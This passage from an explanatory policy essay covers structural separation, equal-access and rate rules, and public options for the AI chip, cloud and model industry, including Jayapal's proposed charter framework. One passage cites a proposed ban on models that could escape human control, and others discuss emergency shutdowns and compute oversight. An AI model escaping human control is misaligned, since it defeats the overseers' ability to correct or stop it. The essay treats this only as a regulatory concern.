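# Structural Separation, Public-Utility Rules and Public Options for AI Chips, Cloud and Models

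## The AI supply chain and the law of monopolies and utilities

Structural separation, public-utility rules and public options are policies that antimonopoly scholars and some legislators want to apply to the artificial intelligence industry. A few firms design the specialised chips that AI runs on, rent out computing power and build the leading models, and several do more than one of these things. Structural separation would split those firms up. Utility rules would require firms to serve every customer on equal terms, perhaps at prices a regulator sets. Under a public option, the government would offer its own computing power or models alongside private ones.

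People who study the dangers of advanced AI are interested in the same firms for another reason. If only a few companies can supply what a dangerous system needs, a government that supervises those companies has some control over the system. A reform that spreads supply across more companies could weaken that control, while one that puts the suppliers under a regulator could strengthen it.

### One question to a chatbot

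Two American law professors, Narechania and Sitaraman (2024), in *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*, divide the industry into four layers: chips, cloud computing, models and applications. Together these make up the AI stack. Their illustration is a request to ChatGPT for a joke about AI. (One of them tried it and reports that the joke was not funny.)

The user types the request into an application, ChatGPT, which passes the text to a model, at that time OpenAI's GPT-4. A model is a huge collection of numbers, called parameters or weights, which the developer sets by training it on enormous amounts of text. The model uses these numbers to calculate a reply piece by piece. It runs on servers in a data centre of Microsoft's cloud business, Azure. The servers use chips that Nvidia designed and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC fabricated. TSMC prints the circuits with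 photolithography machines. Only the Dutch firm ASML makes the machines needed for the smallest chips, and they cost up to $200 million each.

OpenAI used a great many chips to train the model long before anyone asked it a question. "Compute" is the usual word for the computing power needed to train a model and generate its answers, and for the chips and data centres that supply that power.

Outsiders can get access to a model in one of two ways. OpenAI keeps the weights of its leading models private and lets other firms' software send requests through a programming interface (API). Other developers publish the weights, creating an open-weight model that anyone can download, run and modify. These developers can't recall the copies or see what people do with them.

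### How concentrated each layer is

Nvidia has about 90% of the market for AI accelerators, the chips that do the heavy arithmetic, according to 虎嗅网's *英伟达，“护城河”遭围攻* (2026), an article from the Chinese business press. But it supplies only about 60% of the world's AI computing power, according to an estimate in Hindustan Times' *Nvidia’s rivals, from AMD to Google, and the chips they are betting on* (2026). The gap probably comes from Google, which has kept most of its own chips, the TPUs, for its own data centres, so they add to the world's computing power without being sold. The higher figure would help a lawyer show that Nvidia dominates chip sales, but the lower one is a better guide to how much AI work depends on Nvidia.

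Nvidia's prices suggest market power. 虎嗅网's article puts the price of a top Nvidia chip at about $30,000 and the company's margin at 75%, some 20 points above its nearest competitor's. It also counts about 150 companies developing more than 200 rival designs. The most serious rival is Google's TPU, which Broadcom helps make. Josh You, in *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents*, estimates that Broadcom shipped roughly 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026. Together they had as much computing power as two million Nvidia H100s, a common chip of 2023 and 2024, and twice as much as the previous quarter's shipments. Emberson, in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, finds that capacity has grown about 3.3 times a year since 2022, and market shares can shift quickly when the total grows this fast.

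Competition among chip designers does little to create competition among the companies that supply them. Narechania and Sitaraman found that only Samsung fabricated chips as small and powerful as TSMC's, and that ASML had no competitor. A chokepoint is a stage with so few suppliers that whoever controls them controls the stages that follow. The tightest chokepoints in AI are below Nvidia in the supply chain.

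Customers worldwide spent $168 billion on cloud services in the third quarter of 2026, up 55% in a year. *Cloud Market Share Q3* (Haranas, 2026) reports the market shares calculated by Synergy Research Group: Amazon Web Services 26%, Microsoft 19%, Google 16%, and Oracle and Alibaba 4% each. The three leaders' combined share fell only from 62% to 61% over the year, although Amazon lost three points and Google gained three.

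Those figures cover all cloud infrastructure, much of which has nothing to do with AI. The research group Epoch AI counts AI chips instead, and finds more concentration and a clearer trend. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, the largest of the firms known as hyperscalers, together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. These shares are estimates, and for most of the chip counts in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* database, the highest plausible value is about twice the lowest.

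Good market-share data for models is harder to find. 台灣產經新聞網's *OpenAI與Anthropic形成雙強格局 Google算力策略失誤跌落第五* (2026), a Taiwanese news report, says that the research firm SemiAnalysis saw OpenAI and Anthropic as a duopoly, with Google down in fifth place. This judgement rests largely on the new revenue each firm was adding each month, and it dates from July, before Google released its Gemini 4 models. It is weak evidence that the model layer will stay a duopoly.

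The firms that build frontier models, meaning those at or near the highest level of capability at the time, control less hardware than their prominence suggests. Epoch AI's best guess, published in May 2026, is that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together probably had fewer than 4 million of the about 16 million H100-equivalents in operation at the end of 2025. On that estimate, an authority would miss at least three-quarters of the world's AI compute if it monitored only those three companies, but would see most of it if it monitored the hyperscalers.

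Applications are the most crowded layer of the AI supply chain. Narechania and Sitaraman write that new ones appear seemingly every day and that nearly all of them depend on the same few suppliers.

### Firms in more than one layer

Vertical integration means one firm operates in two or more layers of the stack. The table shows the extent of this integration by late 2026. The percentages are cloud market shares reported by Synergy for the third quarter.

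| Firm | Chips | Cloud | Models | Applications |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | TPU | 16% | Gemini | Search, Gemini app |
| Amazon | Trainium | 26% | Nova | Alexa |
| Microsoft | Maia | 19% | MAI | Copilot |
| Nvidia | GPUs | helps finance smaller clouds | Nemotron | |
| OpenAI | own design, with Broadcom | about 1% | GPT | ChatGPT |
| Anthropic | trying to design its own | 2% | Claude | Claude apps |
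| SpaceX/xAI | | 3% | Grok | Grok app |

Google is the most complete example of vertical integration in AI. It holds around a quarter of all AI compute sold since 2022, according to Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?*, and about three-quarters of that runs on its own TPUs. It has also begun supplying its competitors. *AI: Google's TPU Moment* (Parekh, 2026) reports that OpenAI plans to buy TPUs, that Oracle will rent them out, and that about $400 billion of Anthropic's compute commitments are tied to them.

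Two of Google's main rivals in AI models will depend on Google for chips. The usual worry is foreclosure, in which an integrated firm denies supply to rivals that depend on it or gives them worse service. SemiAnalysis, in the Taiwanese report, describes nearly the opposite. It says Google leased Anthropic up to a million chips with no right to take them back, then ran short of compute for its own models. This could mean that an ordinary contract protects a rival well enough, or equally that Google will write the next contract differently.

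AI developers are now integrating upward into cloud computing as well. Millward (2026), in *Broadcom Q3 Results*, reports that Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, told investors that OpenAI and Anthropic are turning into hyperscalers. Both now appear in Synergy's cloud figures. Nvidia sells to hyperscalers that are building chips to replace its own. Tunguz (2026), in *Squeezing Neoclouds Pushes NVIDIA Back Toward Its Rivals*, puts their purchases at $60.1 billion of the $107.6 billion that Nvidia's data-centre business took in a single quarter. The rest came from AI developers and from "neoclouds", younger firms that rent out AI chips and rely on Nvidia for finance. A rule written with Amazon and Google in mind to keep cloud providers out of the model business would now apply to Anthropic as well.

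### Punishing conduct and setting rules in advance

Governments have two bodies of law for firms like these. Antitrust law mostly works after the fact. In the United States its core is the Sherman Act of 1890, which doesn't forbid a firm to be a monopoly. It forbids a firm to gain or keep a monopoly by shutting rivals out, and it forbids competitors to collude. Someone has to bring a case, define the market, prove that the firm has power in it and show that particular conduct harmed competition. Only then does a judge choose a remedy, which can go as far as a break-up. (Merger review is an exception, since the authorities can challenge a merger before it happens.)

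Under utility law, by contrast, the legislature picks an industry, such as railways, telephones or electricity, and sets rules for every firm in it, whether or not any of them has misbehaved. It often does so because the industry is a natural monopoly, meaning that fixed costs are so large that one firm can serve the market more cheaply than several could. Narechania argued in earlier work that machine learning has features of a natural monopoly. Training a model is very expensive, while serving one more user costs little by comparison.

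Narechania and Sitaraman want more rules set in advance, alongside antitrust enforcement. They argue that antitrust cases take years and settle one dispute at a time, and that American courts have narrowed the relevant doctrines over the past four decades. They also reject the common objection that AI changes too fast for such rules, because the basic organisation of the supply chain is fairly stable. Two years later, that claim looks about half right. The layers are the same and the leading cloud providers have barely changed, but firms have been moving across layers, so a regulator would have had to keep revising its list of which firms belong to each one.

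### The tools

Google's dealings with Anthropic make a convenient example for telling the tools apart.

Structural separation is a rule that bars a firm in one layer from owning or running a business in another. Under such a rule, Google could either supply chips and cloud services or build Gemini, and would have to sell or spin off whatever it gave up. A court can order something similar at the end of an antitrust case, but a separation rule covers the whole industry and doesn't require a finding that a firm broke the law.

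Under an equal-access duty, Google could keep both businesses, but it would have to supply Anthropic on the same terms as any other customer, including its own model builders. Lawyers also call this duty nondiscrimination or common carriage. The second term comes from the old obligations of those who carried goods and passengers for the public.

A provider that offers every customer the same terms can still charge them all a high price. Rate regulation lets a public authority set or cap that price, which for AI might be the hourly rent of a chip.

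Interoperability rules require services to work together through common standards. If Anthropic could move its data and software from Google's cloud to Amazon's at little cost, Google would have less power over Anthropic, even without price controls or separation.

A public option is a service that a public body provides alongside private ones. In AI, the usual proposal is public compute, which is computing power that a public body owns or allocates for research or public purposes, though some people also want public models. Narechania and Sitaraman expect public provision to add competition, guarantee open access and set an "effective price floor". The public price would act more like a ceiling on private prices, since few customers would pay much more for the same thing.

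Policymakers can adopt one of these tools without adopting the others. *Understanding market concentration in the AI supply chain*, Narechania's short guide for policymakers, recommends subsidies for chip factories, a public cloud with interoperability standards, and nondiscrimination rules to address vertical integration. It leaves out structural separation, which Narechania's longer article with Sitaraman includes.

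Compute governance, which comes from a different tradition, uses control over chips and data centres to monitor or limit AI development. Advanced chips are easier to control than software, which is easy to copy and hide, because they are physical objects that few firms can make. Training a frontier model also takes so many chips that it is hard to conceal. American export controls on AI chips are the best-known example of compute governance. Another is customer screening, in which a cloud provider checks who a customer is and what the computing power is for. Both measures depend on there being few suppliers, which is the same concentration that worries antimonopoly lawyers.

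Open-weight models matter to both traditions. They give application builders an alternative to buying access from OpenAI or Anthropic. Narechania and Sitaraman doubt that this will do much to reduce concentration, because anyone running an open model at scale still needs chips and a cloud, and because "open" covers many degrees of openness. Open weights also make oversight harder, because once they are released, no one can control access to the model, only access to the compute needed to run it.

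### Five positions

Advocates of structural separation would divide chips, cloud and models among different owners. Advocates of utility regulation would keep the firms intact but impose equal-access duties and regulate their prices. A third group favors public compute. Narechania and Sitaraman support all three, so the camps overlap. Others put oversight of compute first and hold that any market reform must leave the chokepoints usable for that oversight, a view that is harder to reconcile with the other three. Opponents of restructuring would leave the industry's shape to competition and ordinary antitrust law.

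Some of the disagreements are about the historical record, such as what separation and equal access did for railways and telephones, but more are about measures nobody has tried. It is unclear whether antitrust action against Nvidia would make chips harder to control, or whether a cloud provider with a duty to serve everyone could still turn away a dangerous customer. People also disagree about whether more competitors would make the race between developers more reckless, and whether a government that builds a capable model should release its weights. If the state owns the compute or decides who gets it, someone independent has to be able to oversee the state.

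## The case for separating chips, cloud and models

The argument for structural separation starts from a conflict of interest. A firm that rents compute to AI developers and also builds its own models competes with its own customers, and it can gain when they do badly. Lina Khan, a legal scholar who later chaired the US Federal Trade Commission, makes the fullest modern version of this argument in *The Separation of Platforms and Commerce* (2019), which is about online platforms. One of her main examples is Amazon, which sells its own goods on the marketplace it runs. Merchants compete with Amazon for good placement there, and they risk Amazon making its own version of their bestsellers.

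Khan objects to the structure of such a firm, whether or not it has behaved badly. She finds that the American officials who separated businesses in railways, banking and telephones thought the incentive and ability to discriminate were enough of a threat to justify separation.

Narechania and Sitaraman apply the argument to AI. A company that sells access to its model through an API can charge outside application builders more than its own teams, give its own teams early access to a better version or, at the extreme, cut the outsiders off. In a smaller example, Microsoft's search engine, Bing, might respond to a question about what to do at the weekend by suggesting Call of Duty, a video game Microsoft owns.

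Several software firms have also complained that Amazon's cloud business copied their products and sold its own versions, and Narechania and Sitaraman expect investors to avoid start-ups that risk having their products copied. Khan adds that dominant platforms collect unusually precise data about the businesses that depend on them. A cloud provider knows at least how much compute each customer rents and how fast that amount is growing, which gives it a fair idea of an AI developer's plans.

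Khan lists six aims that officials had for past separations: removing conflicts of interest, stopping firms from using protected profits to enter new markets, keeping essential services stable, promoting diversity, limiting private power and having a rule that was easy to enforce. Some of these aims apply to AI better than others. Google can pay for Gemini with its search profits, for example, but the old worry about protected profits concerned monopolies whose prices the government set. Khan accepts that this worry applies to technology companies only if one objects to dominant firms using their excess profits to enter new markets.

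The argument about stability seems more useful. A cloud provider with no models of its own can't lose money on them, so the hospitals and banks that use its servers would be a little safer if the model business collapsed. (Only a little, because the provider would still lose the developers' rent.)

### When refusing a rival pays

Whether an integrated firm would turn a rival away depends on how much rent it would lose and how many customers it would gain. The following example uses invented figures, except for the 30% margin, which Narechania and Sitaraman give for cloud providers like Amazon Web Services.

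Suppose a rival developer spends $10 billion a year on an integrated firm's cloud, and the firm earns a 30% margin on those sales. If the firm refuses to serve the rival, it loses $3 billion of profit. Suppose the rival also takes in $15 billion a year from its own customers and, without the compute, loses 40% of that business, or $6 billion, to the integrated firm's model. At a 50% margin, the firm gains $3 billion of profit, so it has no financial reason to prefer either serving the rival or refusing.

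That assumes the firm can't find another customer. When compute is scarce, it can rent the same chips to someone else at once, so it loses little revenue by cutting off a rival and is more likely to profit from doing so.

| Freed capacity resold at once | Cloud profit lost | Model profit gained | Net gain from refusing |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $3.0bn | $3.0bn | $0 |
| Half | $1.5bn | $3.0bn | $1.5bn |
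| All | $0 | $3.0bn | $3.0bn |

If the firm resells half the capacity, refusing to supply the rival breaks even when only 20% of the rival's business moves to the firm. If it resells all the capacity, refusal is profitable as soon as any business moves.

The top row probably makes refusal look too attractive. It assumes that the firm saves the other $7 billion when the rival leaves, but a cloud provider has usually bought the chips already. If it saved only $2 billion, say on electricity and staff, it would lose $8 billion by leaving the chips idle and end up $5 billion worse off overall. It would have to resell five-eighths of the capacity to break even. An integrated firm therefore has a strong reason to keep its rival as a customer in a glut but almost none in a shortage, when it can easily resell the capacity. A shortage also makes it harder for the rival to rent elsewhere, so the rival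 will lose more users.

The market in late 2026 looks more like a shortage, since even Google has reportedly run short of compute. Under its lease to Anthropic, Google can't take the chips back, so the sum will matter more when such contracts come up for renewal.

There is little direct evidence that suppliers behave this way. Narechania and Sitaraman mention reports from 2023 that Nvidia preferred not to give large allocations of scarce chips to companies trying to compete with it. They also mention Microsoft's threat to cut off rival search engines that used its data to train their own AI. Neither case involved a cloud provider refusing compute to a competing model developer.

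Economists' standard reply is that a firm this powerful can usually profit by charging the rival more instead of refusing to supply it. Khan accepts that refusal is profitable only under certain conditions, but she thinks digital markets often meet them.

Refusal is also the crudest option. The firm could keep all $10 billion of rent and deliver the newest chips to the rival a few months late. If that moved 10% of the rival's business to the firm, the firm would gain $750 million a year. The rival might never be able to prove that the delay was deliberate.

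### Why a ban rather than a duty

Late chip deliveries show why advocates of separation distrust the milder remedy, an equal-access duty. To enforce such a duty, a regulator has to either compare the prices and service an integrated firm gives its own teams with those it gives outsiders, or wait for complaints. Narechania and Sitaraman point out that customers may be afraid to report a supplier they can't do without. Under a separation rule, the regulator only has to check whether the company owns the forbidden business.

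Khan found the same reasoning at the Federal Communications Commission, the American telephone regulator, when it considered letting telephone companies into computing around 1970. The commission doubted it could catch subtle favouritism, partly because even the firm being harmed might not know about it.

She concedes that a simple rule also forbids combinations that do no harm. Narechania and Sitaraman acknowledge that AI might lose some benefits of integration. Nvidia attracts talented engineers partly because they can work on its supercomputers as well as design chips. A company that knows exactly what its models have to calculate can design a chip for that job. They also warn that it is hard to tell whether a company's technical case for integration is true or a pretext for shutting rivals out. They want a regulator with its own experts and the power to demand technical information, which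 would take more administration than the simple rule seems to require.

Separation works by removing the cloud company's gain from foreclosure. A cloud company with no model business gains nothing when a developer loses users, so turning away a $10 billion customer either loses it money or, in a shortage so severe that it can resell the capacity at once, makes no difference. In such a shortage, however, another developer could pay the cloud company to drop the rival, and any payment up to $3 billion would leave both of them better off. A separated supplier can also choose its customers and charge them different prices, as Narechania and Sitaraman acknowledge. They therefore see equal-access rules as a complement to separation, and Khan found that most past separations came with such rules.

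Ties short of full ownership leave a similar gap. A cloud company with a 20% stake in the developer that gains the $6 billion of business would still be entitled to a fifth of the profit, or $600 million. Such ties can be large. Microsoft, for example, supplied much of OpenAI's funding.

Khan distinguishes complete bans from weaker, partial ones, which let a company keep the second business but require it to use a separate affiliate. Under a partial ban, Google could keep Gemini in a subsidiary that rented compute on published terms. But the parent company would still collect the profits of both businesses, so the incentive in the calculation above would remain. Someone would also have to police the dealings between the two businesses, so a partial ban loses much of the ease of enforcement that makes separation attractive.

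### Where to cut

Supporters of separation propose different splits. Narechania and Sitaraman emphasize separating the cloud from the layers above it. They would treat cloud computing as a commodity, like electricity, that is open to all kinds of uses, and they expect providers to improve the cloud itself once they can no longer rely on their other products. One company could keep both chips and cloud if regulators decided that the two work better together. Sitaraman's shorter essay, *Antimonopoly and Artificial Intelligence*, recommends separating the layers so that firms are not vertically integrated at all, and it does not include that exception. Google could keep its TPUs with its cloud under the joint article's proposal, but probably not under the essay's.

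The AI Now Institute, a research group that criticises the power of large technology companies, gives the longest list of splits in *Promote a Sharp-Edged Competition Toolkit to De-Rig the AI Market*. It offers them as examples of what separation "may look like". A foundation model here is a large general-purpose model that others build on. The right-hand column shows how each split would apply to the industry in late 2026.

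| Split on the AI Now Institute's list | Likely effect |
|---|---|
| Cloud companies may not enter the market for foundation models | Google, Amazon and Microsoft would choose between cloud and models |
| Big Tech firms must divest their cloud businesses | The same three would keep their models and rent compute |
| Foundation-model companies may not enter other AI markets | OpenAI and Anthropic would give up cloud and chip plans, and perhaps their own applications |
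| Chip designers may not invest in AI developers | Nvidia could sell to developers but not buy shares in them |
| Private-equity firms may not own energy utilities or power companies | No direct effect on the AI stack |
| Big Tech firms may not own energy companies and data centres | Meta would also have to sell its data centres |

These rules would produce quite different industries. If Google had to divest its cloud, it could keep Search and Gemini together, and Gemini would become one of the cloud company's many customers. If cloud companies couldn't build models, Google might keep the cloud and sell off Gemini, which would have to find customers without Search's support. The rule for model companies could go furthest. If "other markets" included applications, OpenAI could sell access to GPT but couldn't run ChatGPT.

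Of the listed rules, only the one for chip designers clearly covers investment as well as ownership. For other ties, the AI Now Institute relies on closer scrutiny of mergers and partnerships and on fixed rules against self-preferencing, so it would keep conduct duties alongside separation.

### The National AI Charter Act

The most detailed attempt to turn these ideas into legislation is the National AI Charter Act framework, which Representative Pramila Jayapal, a Democrat from Seattle, released on October 1, 2026. It is an outline, and she has not yet introduced a bill. Dayen (2026), in *Organized Money*, a podcast from *The American Prospect*, places it among rival proposals in Congress that range from a formal ban on superintelligence to bank-style self-regulation. Jayapal had worked on separation before, in her Ending Platform Monopolies Act of 2021, which would have stopped dominant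 online platforms from owning businesses that created conflicts of interest. The House Judiciary Committee approved that bill.

Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) describes a new framework that would require AI companies to hold a federal charter to do business in the United States. Companies worth $1 billion or more would need the approval of Congress. A new National AI Charter Authority would decide on smaller companies and supervise companies of every size. Every charter would need reapproval after ten years.

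A chartered company could own AI infrastructure or AI systems, but not both. It also couldn't run a search engine or social network, or own businesses in sectors such as retail, banking and pharmaceuticals. Jayapal would also ban cross-equity stakes, interlocking executive boards and exclusive bundling deals. These bans would block most of the ways companies could get around a rule that only barred them from owning both.

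The safety terms are just as sweeping. A company with a high-risk system would have to demonstrate the system's safety in an isolated government facility and get federal approval before release. Officials and certified nonprofits could keep testing it afterwards. The company would have to maintain an emergency shutdown that federal inspectors could trigger by direct order. Its executives would certify compliance every quarter under penalty of perjury, and its board would include a technical safety specialist, a union representative and a public-interest advocate.

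At a conference on December 1, Jayapal took a question about Amazon, whose headquarters are in her district. Would Amazon Web Services have to choose between its cloud infrastructure and its AI systems, and divest one? She answered that it would, according to Saxena (2026), in *Rep. Jayapal Proposes Glass Steagall-Style Split Between AI Infrastructure and Systems*. (The Glass-Steagall Act separated commercial from investment banking after the crash of 1929.)

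That answer is clearer than the framework itself, which, as Broadband Breakfast points out, doesn't define "AI company" or explain how the restrictions would apply to particular corporate structures. The missing definition could matter more for Amazon than the choice Jayapal described. If owning AI infrastructure is enough to make a company an AI company, Amazon would need a charter even if it sold off its Nova models and kept only its cloud. A chartered company can't own a retailer, so Amazon would have to give up either its cloud or its retail business. If owning infrastructure alone doesn't count, Amazon could keep both. It is also unclear whether Bedrock, the service through which Amazon's cloud customers use AI models, would count as infrastructure or as an AI system.

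The effect of the $1 billion threshold depends on the same definition. Congress would vote on a handful of charters if the definition covers only firms that train frontier models, but if it covers every company that sells an AI application, there would be many separate votes, each open to lobbying.

### Developers with their own data centres and chips

The phrase "infrastructure or AI systems, but not both" fits Amazon and Google fairly well. It is much harder to apply to companies that started as model developers, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, which now have their own chip projects and small shares of the cloud market.

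Read literally, the rule would apply to any developer that owns a data centre, even if the data centre serves nobody else. The developer would have to sell it and rent compute from a separate company. That fits the idea of cloud as a utility, but it would leave developers more dependent on a few data-centre owners than they are now. Developers could also get around the rule easily by leasing an entire data centre for, say, 15 years, which would give them almost as much control as owning it.

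Congress could instead apply the rule only to firms that sell compute to others. This fits the conflict-of-interest argument better, since no rival depends on a data centre that serves only its owner. But Google could then comply by no longer renting AI chips to Anthropic, which is what separation is supposed to prevent.

A test based on market share would avoid that problem and would be closer to Khan's argument, which concerns dominant firms that control a bottleneck. A developer with 2% of the cloud market is far from dominant. But regulators would have to define the market and measure each firm's share, as in an antitrust case, and a fast-growing developer might have to sell its data centres just after finishing them. This may still be the best of the three tests, though its supporters could no longer claim that the rule is easy to apply.

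Chip design is an even harder case. Jayapal wants to stop both chip and cloud companies from controlling models, so a model developer that designs its own chip could break the rule even if it never sells one. Narechania and Sitaraman also see custom chips as a source of some of the most plausible gains from integration. A sensible drafter might exempt chips that their designer keeps for itself, which would have covered most of Google's TPUs until recently.

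U.S. Senator Bernie Sanders's bill, the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, shows what firmer definitions could look like. It defines an AI data centre, for instance, as a site that companies use to develop or run models at scale, or one that can draw more than 20 megawatts and has very dense or liquid-cooled servers. It defines "AI services" as developing, distributing or selling a model whose training took at least 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations.

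Jayapal's drafters could borrow these terms, but the Sanders bill seems to separate a company's AI business from its other business, rather than separating chips, cloud and models from one another. It counts data centres, chips and models as AI business, and its tax provisions refer to a separated company that holds this business. Google's AI operations would apparently be split from Search, and the new company could keep both the data centres and Gemini. Half of the new company's shares would go to a public fund.

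### What separation is supposed to do for safety

Khan's 2019 article makes no claims about dangerous AI. Narechania and Sitaraman claim some benefits for security and reliability. When a critical supplier has no substitute, one failure can affect the whole economy, and if there are only one or two models of a given kind, every application built on them inherits their flaws. These are arguments for having more suppliers, but splitting Google into a cloud company and a model company would leave the number of clouds and models unchanged, at least at first.

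In her op-ed *AI Companies Should Need a Federal Charter to Operate* (The Capitol Forum, 2026), Congresswoman Pramila Jayapal writes that her proposed charter system would ban companies from deploying models that could escape human control, help build weapons of mass destruction or facilitate crime. The government would shut down companies that endangered the public, and executives could face criminal penalties for reckless or repeated offences. She also argues that surveillance, profit motives and concentrated ownership together drive AI's risks. Her press release, *Jayapal Introduces Legislative Framework Establishing National Charter System to Rein in AI* (2026), describes the few people who control AI as locked in a "dangerous race to the bottom".

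Most of these benefits would come from the charter, so Congress could get them without separation. Government inspectors could test Gemini before release whether or not Google owned the data centre, and an integrated firm can maintain an emergency shutdown as well as a separated one. The claim about the race does depend on market structure, but Jayapal doesn't explain why a developer that rents its compute would compete less recklessly than one that owns it.

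Separation might help inspectors in a way she doesn't mention. If developers couldn't own data centres, another company would control the machines running a dangerous model, and inspectors could order that company to shut the model down if the developer resisted. The company would have no model of its own to protect, but it would risk losing a very large tenant, whose rent brings in $3 billion of profit a year in the example above.

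## The case for equal-access duties and regulated prices

A separated cloud company could still favour some customers over others, so Narechania and Sitaraman want equal-access duties alongside separation wherever a supplier is dominant or other businesses depend on it. Congress could also impose the duties on Google without breaking it up, which would preserve any efficiencies from combining chips, cloud and models. Narechania and Sitaraman think duties alone may be second best, because they are harder to enforce than separation.

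### Access and price

An equal-access duty requires a supplier to serve every customer, with limited exceptions (presumably including dangerous customers), and to charge similar customers the same price. Narechania and Sitaraman treat equal pricing as a necessary part of open access, since a supplier could otherwise exclude a rival by setting a price the rival couldn't pay. Utilities traditionally had to publish their prices, called tariffs, and charge only those prices. A cloud company's tariff might list an hourly rent for each type of chip. The regulator would have to monitor discounts, because one for renting half a million chips would be open to everyone on paper but might be usable only for Google's Gemini.

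A duty to charge equal prices protects rivals less than it seems to, because an integrated firm can obey it and still squeeze a rival. Suppose it costs Google $2 an hour to run a chip, and it raises the posted rent from $3 to $6 for everyone. Anthropic pays $3 more an hour. Gemini's budget is charged $3 more too, but that money stays inside Google, and the chip still costs the company $2 an hour unless it turned away a customer willing to pay $6.

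Rate regulation closes that gap by limiting the price itself. Narechania and Sitaraman describe its usual aim as stopping a utility from cutting output and raising prices while leaving it a reasonable return on its capital. The standard calculation is:

hourly price = (running costs + depreciation + allowed return on capital) ÷ hours rented

Suppose a chip, with its share of the server and building, costs $50,000 to buy and $5,000 a year to run. The regulator allows a 10% return, or $5,000 a year, and customers rent the chip for 7,000 hours a year. If the regulator assumes the chip will last three years, depreciation is about $16,700 a year and the price is $3.81 an hour. If it assumes six, the price is $2.62. The company would argue for three years and its customers for six, and with new chips arriving so quickly, the regulator would have little past experience to help it decide.

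A regulator would also have to choose which layer to regulate. If it halved the price of a $30,000 Nvidia chip but left cloud rents alone, cloud companies could keep most of the saving as long as compute stayed scarce, because customers would still pay the old rent.

### The duties in each layer

In the chip layer, Narechania and Sitaraman would require both fabricators and designers to serve customers equally, at least until fabrication capacity is less scarce. TSMC would have to treat Nvidia and the designers of rival chips alike, and Nvidia would have to treat Microsoft the same as a small neocloud. Cloud companies would have to serve all customers and publish uniform prices. In the model layer, the duty would cover foundation models and their APIs, so OpenAI would have to offer outside application builders the same access as its own ChatGPT team. The duty would also cover commercial collections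 of training data.

They add interoperability rules, which make it easier for customers to switch providers. Their example is the telephone network, where regulators made companies connect each other's calls and let customers keep their numbers when they switched. A common API would similarly let a developer move an application from OpenAI's model to Google's with little rewriting, or train a model on one cloud and run it on another.

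Their most ambitious idea is to require competitors to use federated learning. Several companies would train one shared model, each keeping its data on its own machines and sending back only the resulting changes to the model. No company could then keep for itself everything a model learns from its users. But this is in tension with the professors' own worry that applications built on the same model inherit the same flaws, because the companies would compete over applications while all relying on one model.

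### Sharing out 100,000 chips

None of these rules settles who gets the chips when there aren't enough. In an invented example, an integrated company has 100,000 chips to sell at a posted price of $30,000 each and receives orders for 150,000: 60,000 from its sister company, which builds models, 60,000 from a rival developer and 30,000 from a start-up. The company could allocate the chips first come, first served, in equal shares or by auction, and could call any of these methods equal treatment.

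| Method | What is equal | Sister | Rival | Start-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queue, sister orders first, then rival | Orders filled by date | 60,000 | 40,000 | 0 |
| Queue, sister orders last | Orders filled by date | 10,000 | 60,000 | 30,000 |
| Same number each, up to the order | Each buyer's claim | 35,000 | 35,000 | 30,000 |
| Same fraction of each order | Each ordered chip's claim | 40,000 | 40,000 | 20,000 |
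| Auction, honest bids | Right to bid, and price | 40,000 | 60,000 | 0 |
| Auction, sister overbids | Right to bid, and price | 60,000 | 40,000 | 0 |

If a company posts a price and fills orders first come, first served, its sister company has an advantage if it hears about a new chip before anyone else. The regulator could open orders to everyone at the same moment, but it would then need another rule for orders that arrived together.

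Giving every buyer the same fraction of its order encourages buyers to order more than they need. If the sister company doubled its order to 120,000 chips, it would get about 57,000 and the rival's share would fall to about 29,000. A deposit would discourage an outside buyer from inflating its order, but the sister would pay its deposit to its own parent. Giving each buyer the same number of chips removes the reason to inflate orders but encourages buyers to order through several subsidiaries. By ordering 30,000 chips through each of two subsidiaries, the sister would raise its total from 35,000 to 50,000.

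Economists tend to like auctions because the chips go to whoever values them most. Suppose a chip is worth $40,000 to the rival, $35,000 to the sister and $30,000 to the start-up, and every winner pays the highest losing bid. If each bids what a chip is worth to it, the rival gets all the chips it wants, the sister takes the rest, and the price is $35,000. But the sister is paying its own parent, so it can afford to bid $45,000. It then gets 60,000 chips, the rival gets 40,000, and the price rises to $40,000.

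The group receives $1.6 billion from the rival instead of $2.1 billion, but the sister company has 20,000 more chips, which are worth $700 million to it. The group ends up $200 million ahead, even before the rival loses any customers.

A regulator could make that bid expensive by sending any amount paid above the posted price of $30,000 to a public fund. The sister company's payment above that price would then leave the group, so overbidding would make the group $300 million worse off than bidding honestly. It might still overbid if it expected to gain more than that by winning the rival's customers. The start-up gets nothing either way, and a university would probably do no better.

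Narechania and Sitaraman don't choose among these methods. Giving each buyer the same number of chips, with all affiliated companies counted as one buyer, looks the hardest for the sister company to abuse. But it is crude because it ignores how much each buyer would use the chips.

### What regulators have done

Most rules that governments have made or considered for the cloud are about leaving a provider. Cloud companies have charged exit fees, also called egress fees, when customers move their data out. From January 12, 2027, the European Union's Data Act forbids providers to charge customers for switching, including exit fees. Until then, providers may charge no more than the switch costs them. Customers who use two clouds side by side will still pay to move data between them, but only at cost.

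The EU's Digital Markets Act goes further, but only for companies that the European Commission designates as "gatekeepers". On June 25, 2026, the Commission preliminarily found that Amazon Web Services and Microsoft Azure should be gatekeepers, although both fall short of the Act's thresholds for users and revenue, according to The News International's *EU names AWS, Azure gatekeepers under Digital Markets Act* (2026). Clubic's *Amazon et Microsoft bientôt « gatekeepers »* (2026) put the final decision at the end of the year, after a 60-day consultation. By October, the Commission planned to decide in November, according to a Bloomberg report cited in *EU set to name AWS and Azure DMA gatekeepers in November* (Stan, 2026). *EU Set to Name AWS and Azure Gatekeepers Under the DMA* (Pritchard, 2026) reports that the Commission had not confirmed a designation as of December 6, though two unnamed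 sources had told Reuters that one was coming.

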